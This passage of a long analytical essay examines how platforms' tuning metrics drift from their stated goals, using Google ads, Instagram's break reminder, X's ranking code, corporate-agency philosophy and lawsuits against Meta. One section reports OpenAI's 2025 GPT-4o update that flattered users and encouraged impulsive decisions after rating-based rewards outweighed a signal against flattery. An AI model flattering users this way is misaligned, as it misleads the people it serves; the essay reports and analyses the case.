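| First day | 100% | +10% |
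| 2 weeks | 97% | +6.6% |
| 3 months | 88% | −2.8% |
| Eventually | 85% | −6.5% |

A team that ran a two-week test would launch the extra ads, and a team that ran a three-month test would not.

Google's researchers found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on determined how blind they became to ads. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

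The people who noticed the drift worked on improving advertising, and they argued for the repair on the grounds that it was profitable. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper behind the post, makes this argument in its subtitle, "It's better for Users and Business". The intended goal was largely long-run revenue. Short-run revenue had drifted from that goal, and the repair brought the two closer together. Users got fewer and better ads because annoying them had turned out to cost the firm money.

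Google also adopted a new proxy. It could not wait three months to judge every change, so the researchers built a model that predicts long-term effects from immediately available measures of ad quality. They had very few data points because each one came from a full long-term study. The model predicted reactions to many kinds of changes, but they found changes to the look of the page much harder to model.

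### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI tunes its chatbot ChatGPT much as a platform tunes a feed. It scores possible answers with several reward signals, trains the model to produce answers that score well, and runs an A/B test before launch. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version reached users despite the testing.

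The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
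|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight towards approval would look harmless separately and reverse the ranking together.

Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on stored test questions, and the users who tried it in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, and it sided with the users and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

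OpenAI later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. The case matters for the correction test because OpenAI withdrew the flattering version even though the launch metrics had favoured it. The withdrawal was unusually easy, since the company could go back to a model it already had. Its effect on revenue is hard to guess, because people may use a flattering chatbot more, but a chatbot with a reputation for bad advice could lose customers or attract lawsuits.

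Rolling back the update undid the drift it had caused, but did not produce a better measure of what users need. For later launches, OpenAI promised tests for flattery, which are new proxies, and said it would let testers' judgment block a model even if its A/B results were good. Of all these repairs, letting testers block a launch goes furthest towards putting people's judgment above a metric, but it will mean little unless OpenAI actually stops a model that has good A/B results.

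### Instagram's break reminder

In December 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, which suggests that users pause after a set time on the app. Teenagers had to turn it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, had to find out how many did. In August 2026 he told a jury in Oakland, California, that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users had turned it on (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Four American states had accused Meta, which owns Instagram, of designing its apps to hook children.

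Volichenko's team wanted to turn the reminder on by default, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. MLex (2026) reports that the team thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so it narrowed the proposal to 13-year-olds who were just joining. The narrower proposal also failed, and Volichenko testified that the trade-off with the app's core metrics, which measure audience size, had counted against making the reminder the default.

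He also described the pressure on people below the top. If the metrics fell sharply, several levels of leadership would have to report it upwards and "explain why they are kind of tanking these metrics". This resembles the case where each manager fears being responsible for a fall, whatever that manager would prefer. Yet the people receiving those explanations might have wanted the higher numbers for their own sake. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that only Mark Zuckerberg had the power to change the company's culture and that Zuckerberg did not change it, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

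New 13-year-olds are a small share of Instagram's users, so the direct loss from the narrow proposal would probably have been small. Leaders may have expected the proposal to spread to older teenagers, or may have valued young users because they could keep using Instagram for years. Volichenko did not make the decision to refuse, so his testimony is weaker evidence about the leaders' reasons than about what his team expected.

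Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the same court on 25 August. He said the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). An internal document shown in court reported that 1.8% of teenagers used them. This is nine times Volichenko's figure. The difference may be in what the two figures count, since Stanciuc also cites a figure of under 0.165% for teenagers who both switched the tool on and took the break. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low uptake. In his blog post at the launch, he had said only that more than 90% of those who turned the feature on kept it on. If 18 in every 1,000 teenagers turned it on, about 16 of them would have kept it on.

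Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial*, adding that the company went ahead anyway. Low uptake is some evidence for his view, but people also leave useful settings off because they have never heard of them or never get round to turning them on. Testing the reminder as a default would have been more informative, since teenagers who disliked it could have switched it off. Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that Mosseri also objected to the focus on one feature out of many. That is a reasonable objection to judging all of Meta's safety work by this case, but it does not explain the refusal.

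Instagram turned the reminder on for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after its launch. Mosseri told the court that by then the low early uptake was "entirely moot". The states, which had sued in 2023, argued that Meta corrected the problem only under legal pressure. The timing fits their argument, but Instagram introduced the default as part of a wider set of restrictions for teenage accounts, which it may have been planning anyway. Volichenko said a manager had told him that the well-being team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits" (Daily Journal, *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits*, 2026). If so, legal risk already mattered in 2022, but not enough to get the default approved. Meta settled the case for nearly $17 billion the day after Mosseri's first appearance (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta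 agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026).

### X and "unregretted" time

Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that the platform should maximise "unregretted" user time. Taken literally, this is a better goal than total time, because an evening spent arguing with strangers would not count if the user regretted it the next day. The published ranking code shows how much of this goal the software implements.

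PPC Land reports that Musk promised in January 2026 to release the code every four weeks, and that X published a version on 20 January. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes the 15 May release, in which one large model had replaced the hundreds of hand-built features in the 2023 code.

The published weights include penalties for displeasure. By Peter Mick's figures for early December, one predicted "not interested" cancels about 79 predicted likes, so a 0.13% chance of "not interested" would cancel the benefit of a 10% chance of a like. A formula built only to raise activity might not include a penalty this large.

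People can regret the time they spent on a post without pressing the button to dismiss it. Someone who argues for 20 minutes and feels bad about it at bedtime has still replied, and the software counts that reply in the post's favour. At the August weights, a 4% chance of a reply adds 0.2 to a post's score, and the chance of "not interested" would have to reach nearly 0.5% to cancel it. Epstein and colleagues found that people do reply to posts that conflict with their values, so such posts are a likely place for activity and regret to occur together.

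The formula therefore rewards predicted activity and subtracts predicted complaints. Neither measures how people feel afterwards about their time on X, but a survey could. X might run such surveys and use the answers to decide which changes to launch, and this would not show in the ranking code. If it runs none, nobody at the company can notice the gap between what the formula rewards and how people feel. Lack of authority and the effort of changing a weight are unlikely obstacles, since X has adjusted its weights repeatedly within months.

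### Does correction follow the money?

| Case | Immediate cost | Commercial effect the firm could expect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's views, 2011–12 | 20% fewer views | More time in which to show ads | Changed in about six months |
| Google's mobile ads | Fewer ads per search | Neutral or better in the long run | Cut ads by half over two years |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Loss of a version that test users liked | Unclear | Withdrew it within days |
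| Instagram's reminder, from 2022 | Feared fall in audience | Worse, until lawsuits made refusal costly too | Refused, then changed in 2024 |

YouTube and Google gave up an impressive number to improve their businesses, while Instagram would not risk its audience figures for a safety feature. Facebook acted similarly. It removed the extra weight on angry reactions, and users stayed just as active, but Zuckerberg would not launch a broader fix if it materially reduced the main metric.

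This pattern has two other possible explanations. First, companies describe successful repairs on their own blogs, where they have reason to mention that the repair was good for business. Refusals become public through leaks and lawsuits, in which the other side looks for documents about profit. Costly repairs that a company made quietly would not appear in either kind of source. Second, employees who care about users have to persuade colleagues who care about revenue, so they may make a commercial argument for a change they want for other reasons. Goodrow's remarks about advertising are compatible with this second explanation.

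If firms do correct mainly for money, how often they correct depends on how strongly users react to drift and whether anyone measures the reaction. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2024) reports a 21-month Pandora experiment covering almost 35 million people, in which listeners proved three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. A difference of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a platform cuts its ads by 10%, and a short test shows people using it 4% more. Revenue falls to 0.9 × 1.04 = 0.936 of its old level, so the cut appears to lose money. If use eventually rises by 12%, revenue becomes 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 of its old level, slightly higher than before the cut.

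On other platforms, users' long-run reaction may be too weak to matter. In two field experiments, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2025, *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*) found that Facebook and Instagram users respond little to the number of ads, which the researchers treat as the main price of using the platforms. Users might respond more to a worse ranking than to more ads. But if they put up with both, a company could measure the drift perfectly and still have no commercial reason to correct it. It would then need outside pressure to act, such as from courts or regulators, which may be what led to Instagram's reminder.

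A firm would clearly show that it puts its stated goal first if it kept a correction that cost it money for years. None of these repairs clearly meets that test. OpenAI's withdrawal comes closest, because it went against the company's own test results, but nobody outside the company knows whether the withdrawal cost it money.

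## Is the pursued goal the firm's?

Most of the firms that corrected a drifting metric did so when the correction suited the business. We would expect this if the tuning loop serves the firm's own goal, such as revenue or a large audience. But a firm consists of people, contracts and software, and philosophers disagree about whether it can have a goal or only the people in it can.

### When does a company count as an agent?

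In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations that specify how things should be, and acts when the two don't match. One of their examples is a small robot that looks for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. A group agent does the same through its members. It must also keep its judgments fairly consistent, because contradictory judgments can't guide action.

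Majority voting can produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose three executives agree to launch a change only if it raises viewing time and that extra time reflects something users value.

| | Raises viewing time? | Extra time reflects value? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

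A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority rejects the launch. The executives could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and accepting the result that follows from them. The company would then launch a change that two of its three executives oppose. List and Pettit proved that this problem affects a wide class of voting rules. They conclude that a group that stays consistent must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so the group's views can't simply be those of the majority.

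Peter French argued for corporate intentions earlier, in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). His argument rests on a company's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who holds which role and a set of rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's. French's example is Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it may have had private reasons, and one may have taken a bribe, but French says that Gulf Oil intended to join if they followed the procedure and the decision fitted company policy.

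Meta is a difficult case for both accounts because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its shareholder votes. A group that only ever adopts one member's judgments hardly has views of its own. This is less of a problem for French's account, in which a chief executive's decision counts as the company's when he makes it in that role. If Zuckerberg left, his successor inherited the same metrics, launch reviews and bonus rules, and the company kept tuning its platforms the same way, the aim would not be Zuckerberg's alone.

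### The argument in four premises

The case for calling the aim the firm's runs as follows:

1. The firm has procedures for adopting aims.
2. It adopted the metric through those procedures.
3. It decides launches by the metric.
4. It can replace the metric.
5. Therefore the aim of raising the metric is the firm's.

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric fits all four premises. The News Feed team adopted it as its goal, Zuckerberg reportedly would not launch a fix that materially reduced it, and Facebook later replaced it with a mixed metric in some countries.

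Yet the four premises could also hold for a thermometer. A hospital chooses its thermometers through a purchasing procedure, uses their readings to help decide when to send patients home, and can buy different ones. That doesn't make low readings the hospital's aim. The premises establish that the firm chose the number and can be asked to justify the choice. The argument also needs the firm to want the number to rise, either for its own sake or for what the increase brings, and Zuckerberg disputed this under oath.

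### What Zuckerberg said about time

On 18 February 2026 Zuckerberg testified before a Los Angeles jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM, had sued Meta and Google's YouTube, saying their apps had hooked her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg said his goal for 2016 was to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Grilled On Usage Goals and Underage Users At California Trial*. AAP reports that a 2014 email also contained a goal of a double-digit rise.

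Zuckerberg did not deny that these were goals, but said that the company had stopped giving teams goals for time spent. In a separate deposition, which jurors in New Mexico watched in March, he called time "one of the major engagement goals" and said that Meta had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). The argument therefore needs little further support for the years before the change, when the chief executive set a target for time and gave teams goals to match.

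The dispute concerns the later years. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that he did not give Instagram's teams goals for increasing the time people spend on the app. Lanier contrasted this with a 2022 document whose "milestones" for Instagram included growth in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle quote Zuckerberg's answer in *Takeaways*: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

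Some independent evidence supports him. In a 2021 written question to Facebook about the metrics it used to judge product teams, a senator summarised testimony by Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the industry (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2021). Even Harris had said that Facebook judged teams by metrics such as the number of sessions and the growth in people active within seven days, rather than by time on the site. He also said that it had abandoned a brief experiment with goals for social impact.

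Zuckerberg also said at an antitrust trial that Meta doesn't "optimize directly" for time, as Lauren Feiner reported for The Verge. This fits the history of the News Feed, since Zuckerberg expected time spent to fall when Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions, and accepted it. The third premise, that launches depend on the metric, is therefore weak for time spent after 2017. It is much stronger for interactions, visits and audience size, which are better places to look for the firm's aim.

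### Is a milestone a goal?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a useful distinction in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket holds margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did, and the detective has made one in what he wrote.

The same test separates a goal from a forecast. Suppose Instagram's milestones rose by two minutes a year, reaching 44 minutes in 2025, and actual use that year was 42. Managers who treated 44 as a forecast would correct it, while managers who treated it as a goal would look for changes that added two minutes. List and Pettit's definition of an agent implies the same test, since it treats a motivation as a specification that the agent acts on when the world doesn't match it.

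By "milestone", Instagram's managers could have meant either a goal or an expectation. The figures are modest compared with the old target. Growth from 40 minutes to 46 over three years is about 4.8% a year, while 12% annual growth would have reached about 56 minutes in the same period. The milestones therefore look more like expectations, although a company can also set itself an easy goal.

Other documents are harder to read as forecasts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" had been "to get on track to pass TikTok in terms of time spent". *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that in a 2022 performance review he described his primary goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". People write performance reviews to show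 how well they met their goals. If Mosseri fell short of a stretch goal, he would be expected to try harder, not just to revise a forecast.

Zuckerberg's statement and Mosseri's documents can both be accurate, because Zuckerberg spoke of goals for teams and Mosseri of a goal for himself. But Mosseri, as head of Instagram, has influence over what its teams work on, so he can steer them toward his goal without it appearing on any team's list. Most of the internal documents about time that Lanier showed were from 2017 or 2018, so the evidence that time remained a goal after that consists of a few items from Mosseri.

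### Evidence of value, or something Meta wanted?

Zuckerberg's other defence was that Meta tracks time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, not as a goal in itself. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that people do more of what is valuable to them, and that assuming this differs from asking a team to get people to spend more time.

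A firm that uses a number purely as evidence should rely on it less when better evidence arrives. The noisy metric used earlier to show regressional Goodhart can illustrate this. Let a change have a true value to users $V$, with mean zero and variance 1. Minutes give a reading $M$ of that value with an error variance of 3, and a survey gives a reading $R$ with an error variance of $s$, which shrinks as the survey grows. If all the errors are independent and normal, the best estimate of the value is

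$$E[V \mid M, R] = \frac{M/3 + R/s}{1 + 1/3 + 1/s}$$

Suppose a change reads +2 on minutes and −1 on the survey.

| Survey | Error variance ($s$) | Estimated value | A firm that cares only about value | A firm that cares only about minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | +0.20 | Launches | Launches |
| Medium | 1 | −0.14 | Rejects | Launches |
| Large | 0.1 | −0.82 | Rejects | Launches |

With a small survey, the two firms behave alike, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. They behave differently once they have good direct evidence. This is a small-scale version of the correction test, and it explains why a firm that never asks its users can keep calling minutes a proxy without any evidence to contradict it.

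Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that this could be true but that he did not think it applied here. Lanier later produced an internal "youth empathy" document that mentioned "known negative effects" of more screen time, such as disrupted sleep. If Meta used teenagers' minutes only as evidence of value, such findings should have made it trust that evidence less. The document shows that someone at Meta had written the effects down, but not whether anyone who set the milestones took them into account.

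Besides wanting minutes for their own sake or using them as evidence, a company can want them as a means to something else. More viewing leaves more room for advertisements and takes attention away from competitors. Zuckerberg said that time was one of the few ways to measure Instagram against TikTok. A football team counts goals to measure its success, but it also wants them because they win matches.

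Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years, told Bansal that managers often framed growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent" (*Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, 2026). Stonelake has sued Meta over other matters, so she is not a neutral witness. Zuckerberg rejected the commercial argument, saying that people who have a bad experience will stop using the product and that he doesn't care about the next quarter (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026).

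His argument is sound within its limits, but the reason it gives for caring about users' experience is that they might leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that fears only losing its users can take away nearly all the benefit they get. A goal of long-term use therefore differs from a goal of value to users, although both would rule out the worst short-term tricks.

On balance, the goal is still the firm's even when the metric is called a "proxy". Before 2017 Meta plainly wanted more of users' time. Since then it has sought a large and lasting audience, and has wanted users' time at least as a means to that and as a mark of success against competitors. It is harder to establish from its chief executive's testimony whether Meta has also wanted value for users when the audience figures favor a different choice.

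### Many constraints, or one goal?

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that organisations have a single goal. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that managers look for actions that satisfy a set of requirements, and that it is often arbitrary to call one requirement the goal and the others constraints.

An invented choice between three ranking formulas shows what he meant.

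| Formula | Minutes per day | Complaints per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 2 |
| Q | 44 | 4 |
| R | 46 | 9 |

One firm maximises minutes, allows at most five complaints, and chooses Q. Another firm minimises complaints, requires at least 43 minutes, and also chooses Q. Nobody could tell from this choice alone whether minutes were the goal and complaints the guardrail, or the other way round.

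Suppose engineers then develop formula S, with 48 minutes and five complaints, and formula T, with 43 minutes and three complaints. The first firm switches to S and the second to T. After a year of weekly launches chosen this way, people would spend far longer on the first platform, and far fewer would be annoyed by the second. A tuning loop makes thousands of such choices, so their overall direction is better evidence of the firm's goal than any single launch.

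Simon observed that people tend to call a requirement a goal when it motivates the decision-maker or guides the search for new options, and a constraint when they use it only to check options they have already found. In the tuning loops described earlier, engineers and software agents search for changes that raise the main metric and then check the guardrails. By Simon's own account, then, the main metric is more goal-like than the guardrails. His objection still matters for how we describe the firm's aim, which is closer to "more minutes within limits on complaints, cost and legal risk" than to "more minutes".

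Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that people have goals but groups of people do not. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who bargain over what it will do. The bargains often leave conflicts unresolved. One department pursues sales while another pursues steady production, each by its own standard, and top managers deal with conflicting problems one at a time.

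Between 2017 and 2019, Facebook's managers focused first on falling comments, then on visits, then on public content, while other teams tried to reduce the misinformation that the ranking spread. If such teams simply worked toward different ends, and the result depended on which had the most influence that week, the overall direction of the tuning would not be a goal of the firm's.

List and Pettit reply that the members of a group agent can want different things, but the group needs a way to settle their disagreements into positions that it then acts on fairly consistently. The documents suggest that Meta had one. When a safety proposal conflicted with the main metrics, the metrics tended to take priority, as with the broader repair to the News Feed and the break reminder at Instagram. Because this happened in different teams, on different apps and years apart, it looks more like a policy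 than a series of separate bargains. However, the record consists largely of disputes that leaked or reached a court, so it may overstate how often the metrics took priority.

### Official and operative goals

If a company says it wants one thing but consistently does another, we need a way to decide which is its goal. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals, the general purposes stated in its charter, annual reports and executives' speeches, from its operative goals, which determine what it does. He wrote mainly about hospitals, where "caring for patients" leaves open how much money goes to research, teaching or treating people who can't pay.

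An operative goal can be a sincere attempt to make an official one specific. Meta's official goal, in Zuckerberg's words to the jury, is "delivering value". Engineers can't run an A/B test on that phrase, so somebody has to choose a number. Facebook's 2021 reply to the senator said that its process for goals and incentives had "the goal of building the best app over the long term", which is also an official goal and would fit almost any metric.

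An operative goal can also undermine the official goal that justifies it. In an internal message quoted at the trial, an employee described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way". This was only one employee, perhaps exasperated, and Zuckerberg rejected this kind of description. But the complaint makes sense only if the employee thought the operating policy no longer served the stated purpose.

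The gap between the two kinds of goal doesn't count against the view that the aim is the firm's. If a person says she wants to save money but spends it every weekend, the goal she pursues at the weekend is still her own. Perrow's work raises a different difficulty. He thought that operative goals reflect the interests of whichever group dominates the organisation, which in a hospital could be the trustees, the doctors or the administrators. When decisions at Meta favour the metrics over the safety teams, one could say that the firm prefers the metrics, or that the executives responsible for growth do and have the power to impose their preference.

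These two descriptions conflict only if the growth executives act outside the company's decision structure. If they win because the company gave them authority over launches, French would count the result as the company's aim. It would be theirs alone if they won by hiding results from the board or ignoring its instructions. The February testimony suggests that the company gave them the authority, since the emails and milestones came from top management.

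### Effects that a firm foresees

Even if the firm aims at a large audience, it doesn't necessarily aim at everything that results from pursuing one, such as angrier politics or teenagers who sleep badly. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, illustrates this with two bomber pilots in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). One bombs a school to frighten the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. If the school is evacuated beforehand, the first pilot's plan fails and he must find another target, but the second pilot's plan still works and he may be relieved.

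An agent is pursuing an effect if it would try to make up for the effect's loss. Facebook more or less ran this test in 2020, when it cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. Misinformation fell, activity held up, and Facebook did not look for a new way to make people angry. The anger was a by-product that did not benefit the company, although Facebook had foreseen it for at least a year and was slow to act.

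Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. If that use stopped, a company that measured itself by time spent would see its main metric fall by almost a third and would try to recover the lost minutes. It might not care whether the replacement minutes were wanted. But it could not regard unwanted minutes as a regrettable side effect, because they are part of the total it is trying to raise.

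A person who designs a feature to be hard to put down intends the compulsion, because it is the means they chose. When a company uses a tuning loop to test 1,000 changes and keeps the ones that raise minutes, some may work by being hard to put down without anyone having thought about why they work. Nobody then intends the compulsion, although the company selected the change for an effect that compulsion produced. If the company keeps the change after an analyst explains the mechanism, it does so knowing that the change is compulsive, which still falls short of choosing it for that reason.

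People often overlook this distinction when they judge companies. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme to raise profits and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories. People who read that a company knew of a harm may therefore conclude too quickly that it wanted the harm.

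### Serving the operator and serving society

A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm outsiders. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the entity that creates and controls it. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

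Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples concern Mark, who builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. In both, political polarisation rises. In one, Mark is dismayed, because the goal he specified left out something he cares about. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and doesn't change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved the goal he gave it but harmed everyone else.

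The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell the versions apart by studying the code. They differ in what Mark wants, and his response is the evidence for that. When a platform drifts, calling the problem a technical failure assumes that the firm, like the dismayed Mark, did not want the result. If that assumption is wrong, a better proxy for the firm's goal would leave the harm in place or make it worse.

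Suppose a change would earn a platform $3 million but do $5 million of harm to people who have no say in it. A system perfectly aligned with the firm's profit would launch the change, while one aligned with society would not, because the net effect is a $2 million loss. If the firm expected to pay for the harm, it would bear that loss itself, and both systems would reject the change. Economists call such uncompensated effects externalities, and Korinek and Balwit see laws, markets and social norms as ways to make operators take them into account.

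Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these could be different entities, so their framework leaves the operator's identity open. They also call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Both a company and its ranking software easily meet that definition. The definition therefore lets us speak of the firm's goal, but it can't show that the goal belongs to the firm rather than to the software. List and Pettit's conditions for agency are more demanding because they require a group to form and revise its own judgments.

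### What the courts decided

Courts have to decide cases while philosophers still disagree about corporate minds, and much of the law doesn't require a finding about goals. On 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, then added $3 million in punitive damages. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with her and that the jury assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility.

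Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm to her, but not that it was the only cause. The jury found that the companies knew or should have known that the way their platforms worked posed a danger to minors, and that they did not give adequate warning. None of this requires the companies to have wanted to harm anyone, just as a driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages can be negligent without meaning to hit anyone.

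The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a warning would cost a company $1 million and prevent a 5% chance of $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $2.5 million, so leaving out the warning is negligent. The calculation doesn't include the company's goal. Juries don't have to use this formula, but it shows what kind of question they are answering.

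The punitive damages come closer to a judgment about the companies' state of mind, because the jury had to find malice, oppression or fraud. But malice under California law includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct by someone who knows of a danger to other people's safety and consciously disregards it. For a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the company has a mind of its own.

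Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed during the trial, said nobody disputed that Meta had sought engagement. The open questions were whether it had intentionally addicted users and caused harm in ways the law recognises. The jurors had to ignore the content of the posts Kaley saw because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. Her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the kind a tuning loop selects.

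The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but it could still be overturned on appeal. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Both companies deny that their apps caused Kaley's troubles and point to her difficult childhood.

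In August Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states for $17 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), with an upper limit of $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). This is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement ended a trial over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). Such a claim depends on what the company knew and what it told the public, not on whether it aimed to cause harm. Because the parties settled, no jury decided the claim.

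The proposed terms would directly affect the metrics. Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses, and stop push notifications during weekday school hours. In Simon's terms, outsiders would be adding constraints to the set. Meta could obey every one of them and still search for whatever increases its audience within the limits, so the settlement can change how Meta treats children without changing the firm's goal.

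### Corporate minds made of systems

Some offences require intention or knowledge, and the traditional rules for attributing these to a company work badly when the company is large. US federal criminal law generally attributes an employee's guilty state of mind to the employer. English and Australian courts have often looked for a senior person who counts as the company's "directing mind". A tuning loop may involve nobody who fits either rule. For example, one analyst might know that a change keeps teenagers up at night, another that it raises minutes of use, while the manager who approves the launch sees only a table of results.

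Mihailis Diamantis, an American legal scholar, proposes attributing mental states to the company as a whole. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he argues that jurors should infer what a corporation intended from the pattern of its conduct, much as they infer a person's intention from what the person did. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that an algorithm can be part of a corporation's mind when the corporation uses it to think. Philosophers have argued similarly that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he relies on it as others rely on their brains.

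Elise Bant, who works on Australian law, has a related view, which she calls systems intentionality. A corporation decides through its systems, policies and practices, so a court can read its intention from them. A system is a way of getting something done, and a company that adopts one and keeps it running intends the conduct it is built to produce. On this view a platform's launch rule is direct evidence of its purpose, and a court does not need an email from the chief executive to establish it.

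Captain Cook College, whose case reached Australia's highest court in 2024, sold online courses that students paid for with government loans. When its income fell, it removed two safeguards: a call to check that new students really meant to enrol, and a procedure that withdrew inactive students before they incurred a debt. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. The college understood the risk these safeguards addressed and removed them to raise revenue, which is good evidence of what the enrolment system was for. A platform company would be acting similarly if it removed a guardrail because it was holding down the main metric.

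Critics can object that these theories settle the matter by definition. Lawyers need someone to hold liable, and if corporate systems count as corporate intention, lawyers will find it nearly everywhere. The theories also risk erasing the line between intended and foreseen effects, because a system regularly produces both. Bant's account partly answers this by distinguishing a result that a system is built to produce from one that merely accompanies it, and the system's history can help to tell them apart. If a company keeps adjusting a feature until teenagers stay longer, longer stays are the feature's purpose. If teenagers also sleep less, but no one adjusted anything to cause that, the lost sleep is a side effect for which the company may be liable in negligence.

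Both theories treat the metric, the launch rule and the ranking software as parts of the company's own mind. This is convenient for a court, because a company could not escape liability by blaming its software. Evidence of a purpose in the software is then also evidence that the firm has that purpose, even when the people who run the firm would sincerely deny it.

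## Can a metric replace the goals of the people who adopted it?

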